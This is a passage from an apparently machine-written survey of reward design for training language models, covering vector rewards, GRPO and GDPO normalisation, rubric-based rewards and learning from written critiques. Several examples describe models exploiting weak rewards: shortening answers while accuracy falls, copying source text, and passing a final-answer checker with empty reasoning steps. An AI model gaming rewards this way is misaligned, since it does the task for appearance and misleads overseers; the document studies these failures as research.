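so the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than the unacceptable ones. The same problem arises if a designer wants a robot to keep moving in one direction and doesn't mind which. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets matched no reward. The problem therefore isn't limited to contrived examples.

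In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) captures the task with two scores and a minimum for each. Every blue press adds 1 to the first score and subtracts 1 from the second, while red presses change neither. Each press counts 10% less than the one before it, which keeps the totals finite. The first total must be at least 2 and the second at least −8.

| Policy | First total | Second total | Meets both minimums |
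|---|---|---|---|
| Red in both rooms | 0 | 0 | No |
| Red on the left, blue on the right | 4.7 | −4.7 | Yes |
| Blue on the left, red on the right | 5.3 | −5.3 | Yes |
| Blue in both rooms | 10 | −10 | No |

A minimum on one score can exclude the policies at one end of this list, and minimums on two scores can exclude both ends. Miura proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some vector reward with minimums picks out that set, as long as the designer treats policies that lead to the same behaviour alike. Vector rewards can therefore express strictly more than scalar rewards in this setting.

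The proof doesn't extend to agents that act randomly, as language models do. An agent that picks a colour at random each time gets average totals of 5 and −5, which meet both minimums, although half the time it presses the same colour twice in a row. Adding more scores wouldn't help, because on average this agent presses each button in each room exactly as often as one that flips a coin at the start to choose between the two acceptable policies. Every such score therefore gives the two agents the same average total.

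A single number does work if the reward can take the previous press into account. The designer can give 1 point for each press that differs from the one before. The acceptable policies then get the highest possible total, and the random agent gets about half of it. The original reward lacked information about the past. A checker that reads a language model's whole attempt already has that information.

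Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan conclude from results like these that researchers can keep using rewards, but should check which preferences a reward rules out and consider other ways of describing goals, such as constraints or logical conditions. For a maths problem with a known answer, a pass-or-fail reward rules out few preferences that anyone cares about. These limits matter more for a letter of advice, where one draft is kinder, another is franker, and a careful reader may not be able to rank them.

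### Stating a goal and teaching it

Abel, Dabney and colleagues distinguish reward's role in defining a task from its role in supplying "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Their results and the five conditions of Bowling and colleagues are about defining the task.

Chess shows the difference between defining a goal and helping someone reach it. The result of a game defines winning completely, but a player who loses after sixty moves can't tell from the result which move was the mistake. If a coach points out that move 23 left the king undefended, the player knows what to work on. The coach's comment doesn't define winning, though, because a player who follows the advice still loses if checkmated.

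Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may need more than the reward to learn efficiently, such as predictions of future reward, predictions of what it will observe next, and the behaviour of other agents. They don't guarantee how quickly an agent will learn. AlphaZero learned to predict the result of the game from each position, so it had an estimate long before the game ended. AlphaZero's success shows that the game's result was enough to state the goal, but it doesn't show that learning from the result alone was the best way to learn.

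Researchers had drawn this distinction before the debate over "Reward is enough". In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) judge the rewards an agent learns from by whether they lead to evolutionary success. An animal succeeds by having descendants, but it learns from things it feels every day, such as hunger and pain.

Two rewards can even state the same goal and differ in how well they teach it. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) separate what a description of a goal expresses from how easy it is to compute with or learn from. Their example is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to a distant goal. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that the best behaviour is certain to stay the same if the extra reward for moving from situation $s$ to $s'$ has the form

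$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is a score for progress and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. A runner preparing for a marathon could get a reward for improving on the previous day's time, but would also need a penalty for getting slower. Without the penalty, the runner could collect rewards forever by slowing down and improving again. With it, gains and losses cancel, and the runner gets daily feedback while the goal stays the same.

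The toxicity experiment by Wu, Hu and colleagues shows that such a change can matter in practice, because the model learned essentially the same goal better from sentence scores than from a whole-text score.

Evidence about whether a single number can state a goal therefore doesn't settle which feedback teaches best. In the ten-step puzzle that Xu and colleagues analysed, a pass-or-fail reward identifies the correct solution perfectly, but a learner that is also told where its first error is can find that solution far sooner. When a task has a reliable test, the argument for richer feedback has to rest on such gains in learning. Designers who train on comments still need the test to decide which of two trained models is better, because comments on each model's work don't rank the models.

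## Rewards with several scores: vectors and rubrics

A model can't learn from a vector reward until its designers choose a rule for comparing the scores of different attempts. That rule determines how much of the extra detail reaches the model.

### Four ways to act on a vector

The previous section compared three plans that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals. The common rules lead to different choices among them.

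| Rule | How it works | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by a weight and add | (10, 0) or (0, 10), depending on the weights |
| Priority order | Compare the first score, and use the second only to break ties | (10, 0) |
| Threshold | Reject any plan that scores below 3 on either goal | (4, 4) |
| Set of policies | Keep every plan that no other plan beats on both goals, and choose later | All three |

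As the previous section showed, no weights make a weighted sum choose (4, 4). A plan at (6, 6) would win with equal weights.

Average scores can hide the problem. A model that picks each extreme plan half the time averages (5, 5), which is higher than the balanced plan's (4, 4) on both goals, although none of the model's choices is balanced. Designers who want every answer to be balanced therefore have to apply a threshold to each attempt's scores rather than to their average.

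Most language model training combines the scores in a weighted sum, sometimes with a threshold added. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained models to describe images, with separate scores for correctness, completeness and language quality. The language score counts only if the description's length is within a set range relative to a reference description. Their comparisons show why one score may not be enough. An earlier model, CapRL-3B, was trained to write descriptions that help another model answer questions about an image. It scored 12.6 points higher than the original model on a test of usefulness but 16.6 points lower in head-to-head comparisons of quality, and its descriptions were three times as long.

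### Separate scores for parts of a text

In a 2023 experiment, an early example of vector rewards for language models, Wu and colleagues scored long answers for relevance, accuracy and completeness. At the time, developers usually asked people to choose the better of two answers, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and then trained the policy on the reward model's single score. Wu and colleagues instead asked people to mark each kind of error in an answer and trained a separate reward model to detect each kind.

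Each score goes to the token where the scored part of the text ends. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T^k_j)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j),$$

where $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to part $j$ of answer $y$ to question $x$, $w_k$ is the weight of that model, and $T^k_j$ is the position of the part's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

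One of their examples is a two-sentence answer. The first sentence wrongly states that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, and the second correctly states that it boils at a lower temperature there. The first gets −0.5 for accuracy and the second gets +0.5. Each gets +0.3 for relevance, and the whole answer gets +0.3 for completeness. A preference model instead gives the answer a single score of −0.35. Training uses PPO, an older algorithm that bases each token's advantage on the rewards that come at or after it, so the error in the first sentence doesn't count against the second.

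The gain over preference training was modest. People rated the new model's answers better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. Both kinds of feedback took workers about six minutes per question, so the more detailed kind required no extra labour. It also made the grading more reliable. The reward model for completeness matched human judgments on 70.9% of pairs of answers, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model. Narrow questions seem to be easier to judge than broad ones, which is also a main argument for rubrics.

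Wu and colleagues also trained a few policies with different trade-offs by changing only the weight on relevance. Cutting it from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers almost 50% longer. The share of sentences that the reward model classified as accurate rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of passages it classified as relevant fell from 64% to 43%. When they removed the relevance score entirely, the model copied large amounts of text from its source material, which made its answers very complete.

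### What GRPO loses and GDPO recovers

Standard GRPO needs a single total for each attempt, so developers first add up the attempt's scores. *GDPO*, a January 2026 paper from NVIDIA, showed that normalising these totals discards information about how attempts differ.

Suppose there are two binary rewards, for correctness and format, and two attempts in a group. If one attempt fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the better attempt passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71, so the better attempt gets the same advantage whether it passes one test or both.

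GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) reverses the order. It normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},$$

where $r_{k,j}$ is the score of attempt $j$ on reward $k$. When the better attempt passes both tests, each test contributes ±0.71, and the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41. When it passes only one, the other reward is the same for both attempts and contributes nothing, so the advantages stay at ±0.71. A last step rescales the advantages across all the tasks in a batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

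Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, also fixes this example. The advantages become ±0.5 for one test passed and ±1 for two. But when the NVIDIA researchers tried it on a task that requires calling software tools, the model never learned the required format.

GDPO doesn't recover everything. The researchers give an example with three attempts, in which the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). Each total is 1, so GRPO gives no update. They write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward on its own:

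| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward, normalised | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.15 |
| Second reward, normalised | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.15 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the normalised scores cancel, so GDPO gives no update either. Unequal weights would prevent this in both GDPO and GRPO.

Suppose that in a group of four attempts, only the first is correct and only the second and third have the right format. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO treats the first three attempts alike. GDPO gives them +0.63, +0.37 and +0.37, because a success that is rarer within the group counts for more. In effect, GDPO weights each reward according to how much it varies within the group, but it still produces one number per attempt.

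The NVIDIA researchers tested the method on tool use and competition mathematics. The tool task rewarded correct calls and correct format, and the mathematics task rewarded correctness and a length of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results for some of the models, with mathematics tested on AIME, a difficult competition.

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
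| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, answers too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, answers too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

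On AIME, neither method made the models more accurate than they were before training. GDPO shortened the answers with less loss of accuracy than GRPO. On easier mathematics tests, the two methods were close for the larger models, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

The tool results have only partly held up elsewhere. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *SAW* on a newer version of the same test. GDPO scored higher with the 1.5-billion-weight model (33.8% against 32.6%) but lower with the 3-billion-weight model (35.6% against 36.3%).

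### The pull of the easiest reward

Writing a short answer is easier than writing a correct one. In the mathematics experiment, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached nearly the maximum length score within about 100 updates under both methods, while its correctness score fell. Correctness later recovered under both methods, but more fully under GDPO.

Giving length a smaller weight had little effect unless the cut was large. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. For GRPO, this may be partly because the weight can cancel out. If every attempt in a group is wrong, the total rewards differ only in their length scores, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether length is worth 1 point or 0.25.

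Making the easy reward depend on the hard one worked better. The researchers paid the length reward only for correct answers:

| Attempt | Ordinary sum | Length paid only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Under the ordinary sum, a short wrong answer is worth as much as a long correct one. The new rule uses length only to separate correct answers from one another, which is close to a priority order. DeepSeek-R1-7B trained with GDPO and this rule got 57.7% on AIME, up from 55.4% before training, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. With GRPO and the same rule, it got 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were too long. Both the rule and GDPO's normalisation seem to matter.

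When nearly all attempts do well on one reward, the remaining differences may be noise, but GDPO still enlarges them to the same scale as the other rewards. In an example from He and colleagues, random differences of 0.05 on a skill the model has already learned become advantages of 1.41, compared with 1.73 for a real difference on a skill it is still learning. Their method gives more weight to rewards that still vary a lot relative to their average. Added to GDPO, it raised tool accuracy by 0.2 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger.

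*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the average score as a share of the maximum and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight falls as $s$ rises. With $\gamma = 1$, a format reward that averages 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight, and a correctness reward that averages 0.4 keeps 60%. Correctness was higher than with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, though each setting had only one training run.

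Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan study rewards that tend to rise and fall together or move in opposite directions in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*. They remove the correlation between the normalised scores before adding them. This balances tasks whose rewards overlap against tasks whose rewards conflict, but it can't undo the cancellation in the three-attempt example. For two rewards with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the transformed scores add up to the original sum divided by $\sqrt{1+\rho}$, so a sum of zero stays at zero.

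### From criteria to a reward

The criteria of correctness, format and length are the same for every task, and simple programs can check them. But the criteria for a good answer to a medical question depend on the question, so rubrics give each task its own list.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built such lists at Scale AI for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. They had a language model write each rubric from the question and a reference answer. They instructed it to write criteria that a reader could check without outside knowledge, and to label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average.

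One question concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. In abbreviated form, with the weights that the researchers gave to each category in training, the rubric is:

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
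|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains what the patient's base deficit indicates | Optional | 0.3 |
| Doesn't give the full dose without mentioning the risks | Pitfall | 0.9 |

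In the separate scoring method, the software adds the weights of the criteria the answer meets, as in the programming example earlier, and divides by the total weight. This makes scores comparable across rubrics of different lengths.

Like any weighted sum, this one can rank answers badly. Suppose an answer correctly calculates 780 mEq and tells the doctor to give all of it at once. If the judge accepts the formula, the calculation and the use of the data, the answer earns 2.4 of 5.3 points, or 0.45. An answer that recommends 150 mEq without explanation meets only the dose criterion and avoids the pitfall. It earns 1.9 points, or 0.36, so training would favour the first answer even though it is dangerous.

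Bai and colleagues guard against this with a threshold that gives 0 to any answer that fails an essential criterion. Here both answers would get 0, since the second never applies the formula. Under this rule, minor merits can't offset a serious error. But as with pass-or-fail rewards, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails at least one essential criterion.

In Gunjal and colleagues' other method, the judge reads the whole rubric, decides how to weigh the criteria, and gives the answer one overall grade from 1 to 10. This did better in their experiments than scoring each criterion separately, even though it returns less detail.

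The case for separate scoring rests partly on noise. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, many of them cancel in the sum. The variance of the reward's error is then the variance for one criterion divided by

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

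Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. For the seven weights in the medical rubric, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is about 6.4. But a confident tone may cause a judge to make the same error on every criterion, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

### What models gain from rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues measured the benefit by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and varying what the judge could read. They tested the model on 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians had written the grading criteria. The judge returned a single grade from 1 to 10 in every row of this table.

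| What the judge had besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

The best rubric raised the score by 12 points compared with an unaided judge. The gain comes from the judge grading better when given specific criteria, not from more detailed feedback to the policy, which received one number per attempt in every case.

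A reference answer alone provided almost two-thirds of the gain, as did a rubric written without a reference answer. Weaker models could also write useful rubrics. In another test without reference answers, rubrics written by the small model Qwen-7B-Instruct led to a score of 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o's. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

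The details of rubric design mattered less. Training with only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for all of them. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rubric training beat training with an unaided judge by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on the full HealthBench.

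Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues provide a second comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). They took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations and had a large model write a checklist for each. The model used answers of varying quality to list the ways an answer could fail. It wrote each item as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?", and gave it a weight from 0 to 100.

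The same large model then graded every answer on every item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 grades for each item to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's grade. They used the weighted average of the items to rank the two answers in each pair. They then trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. They compared this with training on the same judge's overall grade and with training on Skywork, a leading reward model.

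| Test | Before training | Overall grade | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (instructions) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (instructions) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The comparison with the overall grade is the most informative because the judge was the same model with almost the same instructions. Its grades improved the policy on every test when the judge used a checklist and made the policy worse on every test when it didn't. The title somewhat overstates the results, since Skywork did better on the two tests of general requests, by a wide margin on one.

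Individual grades suggest that the checklist helped by letting the judge tell good answers from bad ones. When grading translations of a greeting into Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a garbled string in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the garbled string 0. The checking program still gave the garbled string full marks, so the final score depended on having both the judge and the program. Grading all the answers took about four days on eight high-end processors.

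Rubrics have less room to help on tasks with a known answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that they still help there, because a check of the final answer ignores the reasoning that led to it. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. A large model, GPT-5.2, compared its solutions with those of a small model and wrote criteria covering what the small model lacked.

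In one example, the problem has no solution and neither of two attempts identifies the reason. The first factorises the expression correctly and reasons coherently, while the second invents a derivation and guesses a number. The rubric gives them 17/22 and 5/22 (0.77 and 0.23), while a judge that gives one overall score gives them 0.70 and 0.55. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the rubric's wider gap doesn't change the advantages in a group of two attempts. The wider gap helps if it makes the ranking more reliable when there are more attempts or the judge is noisy.

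The results are consistent with a small advantage for rubrics. The small model started at 24.2% on the 2024 AIME test. It reached 62.5% when the large model only judged its attempts as a whole, and 65.0% when the large model used rubrics. Rubrics were also ahead by 2 to 3 points on three other competitions.

### Where the detail is lost

In nearly all these systems, the policy still learns from one number per attempt, as Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. GDPO changes how that number is calculated, but *MemCalib* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use stored memories, points out that GDPO gives every token in an attempt the same number, as GRPO does.

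Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, work out what disappears. If the software doesn't divide by the standard deviation, an attempt's advantage is exactly the sum of one contribution per criterion:

$$A_i = \sum_j A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{w_j\,(c_{ij} - \bar{c}_j)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the verdict on attempt $i$ for criterion $j$ and $\bar{c}_j$ is the group's average verdict on that criterion. Suppose the answer that recommends 780 mEq gets +0.1 for its formula, which half the group got wrong, and −0.1 for its dose, which half the group got right. If it is average on everything else, its advantage is 0. The model learns neither to keep the formula nor to change the dose.

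Spreading an attempt's advantage unevenly over its tokens can restore some detail. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains models to reason about videos, multiplies the GDPO advantage by a weight for each token that is higher in passages containing evidence and lower in filler. This can't help the medical answer, because its advantage is 0 and remains 0 under any weighting.

CoCA instead distributes each criterion's credit across the tokens before adding the criteria together. To find out which tokens a criterion concerns, it runs the policy over its own attempt twice, with and without the criterion in the input. Tokens where the criterion changes the next-token probabilities a lot get a larger share of that criterion's credit. The shares average 1, so the total credit for each criterion stays the same.

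Suppose the medical answer consists of a calculation and a recommendation of equal length. The formula's credit has a weight of 1.6 on the calculation and 0.4 on the recommendation, while the dose's credit has a weight of 0.4 on the calculation and 1.6 on the recommendation. The calculation then gets $0.1 \times 1.6 - 0.1 \times 0.4 = +0.12$, and the recommendation gets −0.12. The two verdicts no longer cancel out, so training reinforces the calculation and discourages the recommendation.

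In experiments with Qwen3-8B, ordinary rubric training raised the average score on seven medical and scientific tests from 55.3% to 60.3%, and CoCA improved on that by a further 4.2% on average. Both methods start from the same kind of verdicts, so this is some of the most direct evidence that a policy can benefit from the separate verdicts themselves, and not only from a better-informed total. CoCA needs extra computation for each criterion it tracks, and it depends on the policy's reaction to a criterion accurately indicating which words the criterion concerns. That is least plausible for omissions, such as an answer that never mentions a treatment's risk, because no words in the answer contain the mistake.

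## Learning from written feedback by revising, predicting and rewriting

Written feedback has to be converted into numbers before it can change a model's weights. Users also want a good answer on the first try, before anyone has commented on it, so training has to use critiques to improve the answers the model gives when it sees only the task.

### Revising and imitating

One solution is to use each critique to produce a better answer, and then train on that answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected human comments on a model's summaries and had a model use them to revise each summary. An instruction-following model judged the revisions by answering questions such as "Does this new text incorporate the feedback provided?" They then trained the original model to write the revised summary from the source text alone,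 so that it wouldn't need a comment later. They called the method imitation learning from language feedback.

Imitation learns nothing from revisions that fail. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* describes a method that does, which its researchers call RLTF. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using critiques from Qwen3-235B, a model with about thirty times as many weights. For each task, training goes through five steps:

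1. The model makes a first attempt from the task alone.
2. The judge writes a critique of up to 200 words.
3. The model reads the task, its attempt and the critique, and makes a second attempt. Its instructions forbid any mention of the critique, so that the new text could pass for a first attempt.
4. A checker scores both attempts, or a judge does so for stories.
5. The software makes good second attempts more likely, and bad ones less likely, for a model that sees only the task.

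The update in the last step is

$$(r' - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x),$$

where $y'$ is the second attempt, $r'$ is its reward, $x$ is the task without the critique, and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the first attempts. The software adds this to the ordinary reinforcement learning updates for both attempts.

In one example, the model had to find a route through a grid and answered that none existed. The critique pointed out a legal move the model had missed and listed the whole route. The second attempt gave the correct moves, "right, down, down, down". Training then made the model more likely to give that answer when shown only the grid. The researchers found that with reward alone, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" whatever the grid looked like.

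Ordinary reinforcement learning can also cover both attempts, by treating them as one conversation and maximising their total reward. But when a second attempt succeeds, this makes its words more likely only after a critique. The model gets better at using critiques, while its first attempts improve about as much as they would anyway. On the logic puzzle Knights and Knaves, first-attempt accuracy reached 35.2% with this training and 37.3% with ordinary GRPO. The skill can sometimes carry over to first attempts, though. On Binary Matrix, a puzzle about distances in a grid of zeros and ones, training on both attempts raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary GRPO.

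The baseline has to come from the first attempts because good critiques would otherwise remove the training signal. Suppose one of four first attempts passes and, after critiques, all four second attempts pass. If the software compared the second attempts with their own average, as GRPO normally does, each would have an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from four correct solutions to a task it usually fails. The earlier formula for silent groups, $p^N + (1-p)^N$ for $N$ attempts, applies here with $p$ as the pass rate of the second attempts. Once most second attempts pass, better critiques produce more silent groups. With eight attempts, 66% of groups are silent at $p = 0.95$ and 92% at $p = 0.99$. RLTF instead subtracts the first attempts' average of 0.25, which gives each correct second attempt an advantage of +0.75. This advantage shrinks to zero only as the first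 attempts become reliable too.

The model writes its second attempts after reading a critique, but the update applies to the model without the critique. The standard correction multiplies each update by the probability of the text without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. Suppose the model finds the one right answer in a thousandth of first attempts and in half of second attempts. The correction for that answer is then 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. Right answers appear 500 times as often, but each is weighted by 1/500, so the average update is the same as without critiques. For long texts, the correction also varies enormously between attempts, because it is the product of a ratio for every token.

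RLTF leaves the correction out, so its update no longer follows the exact gradient of the first-try reward. But training was more stable and the results were better than with limited versions of the correction. RLTF also did better than imitating only the successful revisions.

The table gives results for first attempts, without any critique. The last column is for a second method, explained below. The mathematics models were trained on DeepMath, a collection of 103,000 problems.

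| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | RLTF, learning from revisions | RLTF, predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
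| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains over GRPO are very large on puzzles and modest on mathematics. The gain of 1.6 percentage points on AIME is about half a problem out of thirty. The researchers think feedback speeds up learning most when the test closely resembles the training tasks. This is true of the puzzles, since they generated the training and test sets by the same procedure.

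Some of the benefit may come from the judge's answers rather than its explanations. The critique of the grid attempt contained the full route. In another published example, the model added two numbers wrongly at the end of a long solution, and the critique gave the correct total, 56,841. When a much stronger model supplies answers like these, the method comes close to training on that model's solutions. RLTF did worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500 when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The content of the critiques therefore matters, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the leaked answers.

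A revised attempt can also score well despite poor reasoning. In a puzzle with five islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, the critique correctly objected that the model had accepted one islander's claim without proof. In most of the second attempt's fourteen steps, the model states that some analysis would be useful. It then assigns all five roles correctly without deriving them. Because the checker reads only the final answer, training on this attempt would also reinforce the empty steps.

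### Predicting the critique

RLTF's second method uses the critique itself as training text. The model sees the task and its own attempt, and learns to predict the judge's critique $c$ one token at a time. The software minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

alongside reinforcement learning on both attempts. This part of the training changes how the model writes critiques and doesn't directly reward or punish the attempt $y$. Even when every attempt in a group fails, each one still comes with up to 200 words to learn from.

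It isn't obvious that a model which can predict criticism will make fewer mistakes. The researchers partly explain why it might with the earlier theoretical argument about internal representations. In their analysis, a model that passes a task with probability $\varepsilon$ needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to learn from reward alone whether a given change to its weights would help, which is about a thousand attempts at the initial pass rate on Binary Matrix. Critiques can have an effect immediately, but the proof assumes that they carry information about the aspects of the representation that rare rewards leave untouched. The proof shows that the representation changes, but it doesn't show that the answers improve.

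The experiments are more persuasive. Adding critique prediction to reinforcement learning on both attempts raised first-try accuracy from 35.2% to 88.0% on Knights and Knaves and from 38.4% to 90.5% on Shortest Path. Critique prediction did better than learning from revisions on the puzzles and MATH500, and somewhat worse on writing. After training, the model could also criticise and revise its own answers. When it did this for up to five rounds, most of the improvement came in the first few.

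### Turning a critique into scores for passages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, use critiques to decide which words deserve credit. GPT-4o first reasons about an answer, then writes a critique and quotes the passages that the critique praises or faults. The researchers train a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to produce the same kind of critiques and quotations. During reinforcement learning, this model gives each token $t$ a reward $\delta_t$ of +1 in a praised passage, −1 in a faulted one and 0 elsewhere. The basic update is

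$$\sum_t \delta_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

although in practice the PPO algorithm first converts these rewards into advantages.

One example in Text2Grad is a program that has to decide whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order. The policy's program didn't check the two orders. An ordinary reward model gave the whole program −2, and after several updates the policy still left out the checks. The Text2Grad reward model marked the faulty loop and output a comment saying that the code should check both orders. The updated policy wrote a program that passed every test.

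However, the policy never receives that explanation. The −1 makes the faulty loop less likely, but the policy still has to find the right code by sampling. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* similarly objects that the method turns the text back into the kind of numbers reinforcement learning already uses.

Omissions are a problem here, as they were for CoCA in the previous section. In another example, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's worry that the manuscript may be rejected. The passages marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", and lowering their probability doesn't train the model to add what is missing.

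The researchers compared Text2Grad with PPO trained on a single score and with imitation of revised answers. They also tested a version in which GPT-4o marked the passages without first reasoning or giving an explanation.

| Task | Before | PPO, single score | Imitating revisions | Text2Grad, no explanations | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass, average of four tests | 61.1% | 62.5% | 62.3% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
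| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 22.6 | 32.4 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| Summaries, overlap with human ones | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.275 | 0.291 |

Without the explanations, Text2Grad's passage scores did worse than a single score on two of the three tasks. The policy receives the same kind of scores with or without explanations, so the explanations must help by improving the quality of those scores. Viswanathan and colleagues found that checklists had a similar effect on the judge in their experiments.

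Even with explanations, the marks are unreliable outside programming. On general requests, GPT-4o marked only 46% of the tokens that the trained reward model marked as bad, and the reward model marked only 22% of those that GPT-4o did. On code, the figures were 84% and 71%. Marking more of the text didn't help. When the researchers marked about 70% of the tokens in each summary, many of the marks fell on words like "the" and "of", and the overlap score dropped to 0.196.

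### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

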